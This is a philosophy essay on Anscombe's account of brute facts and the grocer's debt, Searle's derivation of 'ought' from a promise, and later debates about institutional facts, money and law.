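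A critic could raise the same doubt about "unjust". If two people know everything about the man's hardship, but only one calls his delay in paying unjust, it is natural to doubt that "unjust" is a factual word. Anscombe's remark about what is reasonable allows for such disagreements. She could add that people also disagree about whether delivering half-rotten potatoes counts as supplying what the customer ordered, and nobody concludes that supplying is not a fact. This defence works as long as the disagreement concerns borderline cases. To defeat it, the critic would need people who agree on the facts but disagree about whether a rich customer who simply refuses to pay is unjust.

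Sparks discusses such disagreements. He calls the idea that people can know all the non-ethical facts and still be left guessing "at least in part, a piece of philosophical fiction". He distinguishes knowing a fact in outline from understanding it. For example, someone can know that an abortion would be emotionally difficult for a woman without understanding what she would feel. Similarly, one of the debtor's neighbours may know only that he has no wages, while the other remembers choosing between paying the grocer and paying the rent. This difference in understanding probably explains some disagreements about debtors, but two people who have both been poor can also disagree.

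### Where justification stops

Sparks answers the missing-premise objection by saying that the supposed premise is really an institution. He also uses this answer against an old problem about moral knowledge. If a moral belief can be inferred only from premises that include another moral belief, that other belief needs justifying too, and so on without end.

According to Sparks, intuitionists stop the regress with moral beliefs that need no inference. Some choose general principles, which they think people can know much as they know mathematics, and others choose judgements about particular situations, which they compare to perception. Coherentists say that moral beliefs support one another like the strands of a web. The standard complaint is that any set of mutually supporting beliefs would then be justified. Sparks thinks Anscombe avoids the regress because the belief that she owes the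 grocer rests on the non-moral beliefs that she ordered and he delivered.

This works for debts, provided that owing money counts as a moral matter. It is less clear that it works for anything else, as Sparks acknowledges in a footnote. Convention plausibly entitles people to move from orders and deliveries to "owes", but it is less plausible that it entitles them to move from other facts to "just", "courageous" or "ought". If it does, justice seems to depend on how people happen to respond to things. Otherwise, Anscombe needs to explain what the institution behind "just" is.

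A related difficulty is that institutions can be bad, and people have been held to debts under some very bad ones.

### The "must" that a practice creates

Anscombe returned to these matters in two later papers, *Rules, Rights and Promises* and *On Promising and its Justice*. Nieswandt (2016), in *Anscombe on the Sources of Normativity*, combines them with other essays into a single theory, which starts from a puzzle that Anscombe found in Hume. Someone who promises to do something must do it or be guilty of the offence of breaking a promise. But to explain what a promise is, one has to say that it is an offence not to do what one promised.

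Anscombe illustrates the circle with an invented word. Suppose people say "I blip" before a prediction about what they will do, and it is an offence not to make a blipped prediction come true. If asked what the offence is, they can say only that it is going against a blip. A stranger would learn nothing about blipping from this answer. Nieswandt argues that a richer theory of wrongdoing would not help the stranger. Even if all wrong actions fail to aim at the greatest good of the greatest number, he would still want to know why going against a blip is one of them, when merely changing one's plans is not.

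Rights have the same feature. When someone says "You can't move that; the shelf will fall down," one can explain what it is for a shelf to fall without mentioning anything that people can't do. But when someone says "You can't sit there; this is N's place," part of what it means for the place to be N's is that other people can't sit there. Anscombe calls this sort of "can't" a stopping modal, and the corresponding "must" a forcing modal. Nieswandt's examples include an employee's right to his wage, and a grocer's right to his money looks much the same. In "You must pay him; you owe it to him," one can't fully understand the reason without the "must".

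People learn this "must" by taking part in practices. A beginner at chess who hears "You have to move your king, he's in check" is learning both what a rule is and what this one requires. Wilkinson (2025), in *Anscombe's Philosophy of Law*, describes two of Anscombe's other examples. In one, children pile their hands on top of one another, and a child who pulls out the bottom hand is told that it "must" go on top. After a few rounds the children enforce the rule themselves. In the other, a child learns to say "bump" before describing something he will do, and other people reproach him if he then doesn't do it. He soon discovers that he can get them to say "bump" too.

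Nieswandt calls the "must" inside such a practice conventional necessity. The practice itself can be necessary in a different sense, which Anscombe takes from Aristotle, if people would miss some good or suffer some evil without it. Promising is necessary in this sense because people constantly need to get others to do things, and few have enough authority, power or charm to do this without promises.

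Anscombe says little about how the two kinds of necessity are connected, so Nieswandt proposes an answer that borrows from *On Brute Facts*. A debt requires an institution that the statement of the debt does not describe. Similarly, a duty inside a practice requires that the practice serve some good, but that good is not the reason for the duty. On this view, the grocer's customer must pay because she owes him the money, not because credit is useful to society. But if the practice did people no good, there would be no such duty. Nieswandt's example of such a practice is a form of marriage that systematically strips one partner of their property.

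An advantage of this proposal is that it identifies the right victim. The American philosopher John Rawls explained the duty to keep promises as a duty to do one's share in a fair practice from which one benefits. His critic Thomas Scanlon objected that the promise-breaker would then be wronging everyone who contributes to the practice. Nieswandt thinks Anscombe avoids this objection, because on her view the duty comes from the promise itself. A customer who bilks her grocer therefore wrongs the grocer, whether or not she also wrongs other shoppers.

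The proposal also helps with bad institutions. Wilkinson applies it to law, and argues that an unjust statute can still bind people if it belongs to a legal system that protects them, whereas the rules of a ruling criminal gang lack that authority. By the same reasoning, a harsh bill may bind the customer under a decent system of credit, but not under one that exists to enslave debtors. Yet people under the bad system would still say that she owed the money, and by the conventions of their society they would be right. The drawback of the proposal is therefore that owing money, in this sense, does not settle whether someone has a duty to pay it, because that also depends on whether the practice is any good.

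Scholars differ in how they describe the two necessities. Codognato and Dozzi summarize a paper by Yunyan Deng, who sees an apparent contradiction between them and argues that Anscombe resolves it with her notion of a "human linguistic practice".

Pigden's scoundrel would probably be unmoved by this. He can agree that people need the practice of paying their debts and still prefer to be an exception. Nieswandt notes that Hume had no way to convince such a person, whom Hume called a "sensible knave". Anscombe explains why the knave must pay, but she doesn't promise that paying will benefit him or that he will care.

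Even for people who do care, the duty is only what Nieswandt calls "prima facie", meaning that other considerations can override it. She uses Plato's example of a man who should normally return a friend's weapon, but not if the friend has gone mad. Similarly, an unemployed man's need to feed his children might override his duty to pay the grocer on time.

He might also pay the grocer despite judging that he should feed them first. This would be akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting against one's own judgement about what it is best to do. Codognato and Dozzi report that Allyn Fives, in a paper on Anscombe's account of brute facts, Aristotle and intention, criticizes her for agreeing with Aristotle that akratic intentions are irrational. Fives thinks such an intention can be rational if there is a binding reason for it, even when more important reasons count against it. On his view,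 the man who pays the grocer may be making a mistake but is not irrational, because he does owe the money.

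## Searle's institutional facts

Anscombe's customer ends up owing money, but whether she ought to pay is a separate question. Searle went further. In 1964 he argued that a statement about what a man ought to do follows from a statement about the words he spoke, and in *Speech Acts* (1969) he supported the argument with a theory of what he called institutional facts.

### What Searle took from Anscombe

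Smith (2003) points out in *John Searle* that Searle cites "On Brute Facts" when he introduces institutional facts in *Speech Acts*. Butchard and D'Amico (2018) report in *Searle on Normativity and Institutional Metaphysics* that Searle credits Anscombe with the distinction between brute and institutional facts. This gives her too much credit, because she asks only which facts are brute relative to a given description and does not sort facts into two kinds. Chrobak (2011) notes in *O faktach instytucjonalnych* that the term "institutional fact" does not occur in her paper.

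The terms "brute fact" and "institutional fact" were both in use before Searle. Lorini (2000) finds "brute fact" in works by Charles Sanders Peirce from 1904 and Henri Poincaré from 1909, and the French "fait institutionnel" in a work by Paul Cuche from 1932 (*La institución de la realidad social en John R. Searle*).

Searle's wording changed over the years. In the 1964 article he compares marriage, money and promising to baseball and chess, because all are "systems of such constitutive rules or conventions". Smith quotes the passage in Smith and Searle (2003), *The Construction of Social Reality*, an exchange named after Searle's 1995 book. Lorini quotes the later versions in the original English. In 1969 Searle writes that the existence of an institutional fact "presupposes the existence of certain human institutions", and that these institutions are systems of rules of the form "X counts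 as Y in context C". In 1995 he writes that institutional facts "can exist only within human institutions" and that they depend on human agreement.

### From a promise to an "ought"

*How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (Searle, 1964) uses the example of Jones, who promises to pay Smith five dollars. The derivation has five statements, and Searle adds premises to get from each to the next. The last column gives the nearest step in the grocer's case.

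| Searle's statement | What he adds to reach it | Nearest step with the grocer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Jones uttered the words "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars." | Nothing, since this is the starting point | The grocer carted potatoes to the customer's house and left them |
| 2. Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars. | In conditions C, anyone who utters those words makes that promise; conditions C hold | He supplied her with potatoes |
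| 3. Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay. | To promise something is to place oneself under an obligation to do it | None |
| 4. Jones is under an obligation to pay. | People who place themselves under an obligation are under it, other things being equal; other things are equal | She owes him the money |
| 5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars. | People ought to do what they are under an obligation to do, other things being equal; other things are equal | None, because Anscombe stops at the debt |

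Conditions C require, among other things, that Jones and Smith are both conscious and speak English, and that Jones is not joking, hypnotized or acting in a play. In the fourth step, "other things are equal" means that nothing has cancelled the obligation, as Smith would by releasing Jones from it. In the fifth, it means that nothing more important overrides the obligation. Searle holds that every added premise is an empirical assumption, a tautology or a description of how people use words, so none of them is a value judgement.

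Searle differs from Anscombe mainly in making the normality of the situation a premise. A customer who says that she owes the grocer is not also saying that nobody was making a film. Searle needs the premise to get an entailment, and he wants an entailment because he formulates the is–ought gap as a thesis about what entails what. Anscombe's sixth point already allows entailments with normal circumstances as a premise.

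Searle and Anscombe have similar views on exceptions. Searle says that for "other things are equal" to hold, it is enough that nobody in fact has a contrary reason to give, without proof that none could ever exist. But he also describes conditions C as necessary and sufficient for making a promise, while admitting that the list is somewhat indefinite. Anscombe argues that any special context could itself fall within a further one, which gives a reason to doubt that such a list could ever be finished. Without a finished list, "conditions C hold" comes close to meaning that nothing stopped Jones's words from being a promise.

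Searle also puts the institution into his premises. He acknowledges that describing what English speakers do with the words "I hereby promise" already invokes the institution of promising. In *Speech Acts*, as Butchard and D'Amico quote him, he says that brute facts cannot entail an institutional fact "without the addition of at least one constitutive rule". Anscombe, by contrast, does not treat the institution of buying and selling as part of what the debt consists in.

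Searle insisted in 1964 that Jones "ought to pay up, period", and not merely if he wants something. The 1969 version reaches a more modest conclusion, which according to *Searle's derivation of promissory obligation* (Tsohatzidis 2020) is that the speaker ought to pay *as regards that obligation*. In this sense of "ought", which is close to "owes", the unemployed man ought to pay his grocer even if, all things considered, he should feed his children first.

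### Can an outsider draw the conclusion?

The best-known objection is that the conclusion follows only for someone who accepts the institution of promising. Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, thinks the error is in the step from Jones saying the words to Jones having promised. He argues that the word "promise" has a descriptive and a normative part, and that Jones's utterance supplies only the descriptive part. He compares it to words like "infidel". Someone may meet the factual conditions for being an infidel, but a speaker who does not share the outlook behind the word will avoid it or put it in quotation marks. Similarly, one could report that Jones did what people who accept promising call "promising". Flew admits that it would be perverse to stay out of an institution that any tolerable social life needs. Hare raised the same kind of objection in the same year.

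Searle had anticipated something like this. He says an anthropologist could go through all five statements as a report of what certain people call promising and what they think Jones ought to do. In his view, this shows only that there is a second argument, in reported speech, and not that the first is invalid when its words have their ordinary meaning. He also separates the question of whether people ought to have the institution of promising from whether one ought to keep one's promises. He thinks the latter question is as empty as asking whether triangles have three sides. Flew grants the point about reported speech, but replies that using "promise" in its ordinary meaning is what commits the speaker to the institution.

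Flew's comparison does not fit very well. People often use the vocabulary of institutions they dislike without quotation marks. A republican can report that a woman is a duchess, and someone who thinks chess is a waste of time can see that a king is in check. So a critic of promising could probably say that Jones promised, and even that he is under an obligation by the rules of promising, while declining to say that he ought, without qualification, to pay. Flew's objection is therefore strongest against Searle's final step, which Anscombe does not take.

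In *Speech Acts*, Searle also replies to Hare's general view that the meaning of an evaluative word goes beyond the criteria for applying it. His example, as Butchard and D'Amico describe it, comes from the British government's grades for apples. If the ministry defines "Extra Fancy Grade" as having properties A, B and C, then an apple with those properties is Extra Fancy. People usually call an apple Extra Fancy to grade it and list its properties to describe it, but Searle thinks the description entails the grade despite this difference in use. Butchard and D'Amico generally defend Searle, but they doubt that this example establishes an "ought", because the definition does not clearly include a claim that anyone ought to look for such apples.

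Tsohatzidis uses Searle's own theory to argue against the derivation. By 1995 Searle held that linguistic facts are institutional, and that institutional facts create rights and obligations. Since Searle treats statements about obligations as evaluative, Tsohatzidis concludes that even "Jones uttered the words" is evaluative, so the derivation never had a purely factual starting point. Butchard and D'Amico's defence suggests an answer. A premise can report that people *regard* certain words as creating an obligation, and this is a fact about their attitudes even though the report contains the word "obligation".

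Tsohatzidis's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose Tom mistakes Tsohatzidis for someone else and promises to find his lost wallet, when Tsohatzidis never had a wallet. Tom has made a promise, since it makes sense to tell him that he cannot fulfil it. But nobody can be obliged to find a wallet that does not exist. So "Tom promised" does not entail "Tom has an obligation", and the premise that Searle took to be a tautology is false. Searle could repair the derivation about Jones by adding the factual premise that Smith exists, but he would have more trouble listing in advance everything that such a premise has to cover. Tsohatzidis suggests that people infer obligations from promises without strict entailment, in a way that allows for exceptions. Anscombe had said much the same about debts, and on her account the missing wallet would be another exceptional circumstance.

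In *The Ups and Downs of Searle's Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, Aydemir (2025) raises several objections to the derivation but tries to rescue it with Searle's idea of the Background, the abilities and habits that people rely on without thinking about them. Aydemir believes the Background makes it possible to derive "ought" from brute facts as well as institutional ones. Aydemir also sees nothing mysterious in moving between "is" and "ought", because copulas, auxiliaries and main verbs belong to the same grammatical group. This grammatical argument seems weak, because Hume's complaint was that "ought" expresses a new relation. Two verbs can belong to the same group even if a statement using one doesn't follow from a statement using the other.

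### What makes a piece of paper money

Searle explains institutions by distinguishing regulative rules from constitutive ones. Regulative rules, such as table manners, govern activities that would exist without them, while constitutive rules, such as those of chess, create the activity they govern. Constitutive rules have the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, the piece of printed paper that Jones might hand over (X) counts as five dollars (Y) in the United States (C).

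In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), Searle asks how things such as money can exist in a world that consists of physical particles. A screwdriver drives screws because of its shape and hardness, but a banknote can pay a debt only because people collectively accept it as money. Searle calls a function that depends on such acceptance a *status function*. The status gives people rights, duties, permissions and the like, which he calls deontic powers. For example, whoever holds the banknote can settle a debt with it. Searle thinks people can assign such statuses because they have language as well as a biological capacity for shared intentions, which they have in common with other animals, some of which hunt together.

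One rule can build on another. In a passage Tsohatzidis quotes, Searle says that the noises he makes count as an English sentence, and that uttering the sentence counts as making a promise. The first two statements about Jones are related in this way.

Unlike Anscombe's, Searle's hierarchy of facts has a fixed bottom. In Chrobak's examples, the snow at the foot of Everest is a brute fact for Searle and a debt to the baker is an institutional one, whatever they are compared with. Anscombe treats the debt to the grocer as brute relative to the customer's solvency. Her analysis stops at the carting of the potatoes to the customer's house, but even that would not be brute in Searle's sense if "the customer's house" means the house the customer owns, since ownership is institutional.

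Anscombe also writes that "every description presupposes a context of normal procedure", which would include the description of the snow. Searle could accept this. People need language to state that the earth is a certain distance from the sun, but on his view it was that distance away before anyone could say so. Anscombe doesn't deny this. She is interested in what makes people's descriptions true, whereas Searle borrows her word "brute" to describe what would exist without people.

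### Institutions all the way down

Because Searle's account has a fixed bottom level, he has to show that institutional facts rest on brute ones, which Anscombe never has to do. David-Hillel Ruben argued in 1997 that Searle had not shown it. As Chrobak reports, Ruben points out that Searle's book contains no example in which the X side of the rule uses only non-institutional terms. Ruben thinks this is no accident, because the facts needed for any institutional fact will always include other institutional facts. For example, green paper counts as five dollars only if it comes from the government's printers, and a government is an institution.

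Searle accepts that the context C can include institutions. In his exchange with Smith, he says that a Californian wedding, which requires a qualified official, shows how institutions interlock. He could give the same reply about X. The government's authority may depend on earlier votes and documents, but those votes depend on people who raised their hands or marked paper, so each status could still ultimately rest on something physical. Ruben's objection rules out translating "this is five dollars" into a statement about paper and ink alone, but Searle had said in *Speech Acts* that he was not trying to analyse institutional facts in terms of brute ones.

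Ruben made a related point in 2015. If collective acceptance connects the physical world to institutions, it must itself be a mental or a social fact, and so it belongs to one of the levels it was meant to connect. Butchard and D'Amico reply that this is harmless if acceptance partly constitutes the institution, because then the levels were never wholly separate.

Anscombe's version avoids Ruben's original objection because her second point allows the facts brute relative to a description to presuppose the same institution as the description itself. She can allow this because she is not trying to explain how institutions came to exist.

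### Money in the bank

A five-dollar bill is a piece of paper that counts as money. For money in a bank account, Searle suggested in 1995 that the physical thing that counts as money could be a magnetic trace on the bank's computer. In Smith and Searle's exchange, Smith objects that nobody can buy anything with the trace, which records the money as an IOU records a debt. Many debts have no paper record, and it would be odd to identify them with traces in people's brains, since destroying those traces would not destroy the debts. Smith concludes that some institutional things have a Y but no physical X that counts as it.

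Searle concedes that he was wrong to treat the computer traces as money, because they only represent it. He doesn't think this damages the theory, because he never meant "X counts as Y" to define social objects. He calls the formula a "useful mnemonic" for the idea that people give things functions they could not perform through their physical structure alone. The obligation created by a promise on Tuesday still exists on Wednesday, after the act of promising is over, and a corporation can exist without any physical body.

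Smith is not satisfied with Searle's account. Searle had said that a dollar bill is a social object only under a certain description, and that one must ask what is being described. For the bill it is a piece of paper, but for a debt there seems to be nothing. Smith thinks the theory needs an addition, involving records and representations, to account for debts and corporations.

The grocer's debt is such a case, and Anscombe deals with it more easily. She says which events make it true that the customer owes the money, without looking for an object that counts as the debt. It does not matter that those events are over. Her account extends to the bank. "She has fifty pounds in her account" is true because of what the account holder has paid in and taken out, which the computer keeps track of. Searle's remarks about obligations that outlast the promise suggest a similar view, especially as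 he tells Smith that he is analysing facts and not objects.

Searle and Anscombe may still disagree about a debt that everyone has forgotten. Searle tells Smith that institutional facts last "as long as they are recognized", which suggests that the forgotten debt has lapsed. Anscombe sets no such condition. But Searle also says that people can be wrong about whether a bill is counterfeit, because that depends on the criteria they accept and not on their opinion of the particular bill. If he said the same about debts, the customer would still owe the money as long as people accepted the general practice of paying for goods. That seems the better view, and it would bring him close to Anscombe on this point.

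### Contracts and wills

Neil MacCormick, a legal philosopher at Edinburgh, applied the idea of institutional facts to law in his 1974 lecture "Law as Institutional Fact". He held that a legal institution such as contract has three sets of rules. Institutive rules specify what brings a particular contract into existence, consequential rules what follows from it, and terminative rules what ends it. If the grocer accepts the customer's order, they have a contract. She must then pay for the potatoes, and the contract ends once he has delivered them and she has paid.

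According to Lorini, MacCormick accepts Searle's claim that institutional facts are possible only within an institution, but not his claim that an institution is a system of constitutive rules. Lorini uses chess to show that these claims are separate. A player can get her king out of check only in a game of chess, but no rule defines this as a type of move, the way one defines castling. She can do it by moving the king, capturing the attacking piece or putting another piece in the way.

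MacCormick also recognized that the rules for making a contract have exceptions: a contract can exist although the parties did not follow the rules, or fail to exist although they did. This is Anscombe's difficulty about normal circumstances, in a field where people have strong reasons to write the exceptions down. MacCormick thought that the law also contains principles, such as that no one may profit from his own wrong, and that understanding how they work requires considering the law's values and purposes. For example, a court may refuse an inheritance to an heir who murdered the person who made the will, even if the will meets every formal requirement.
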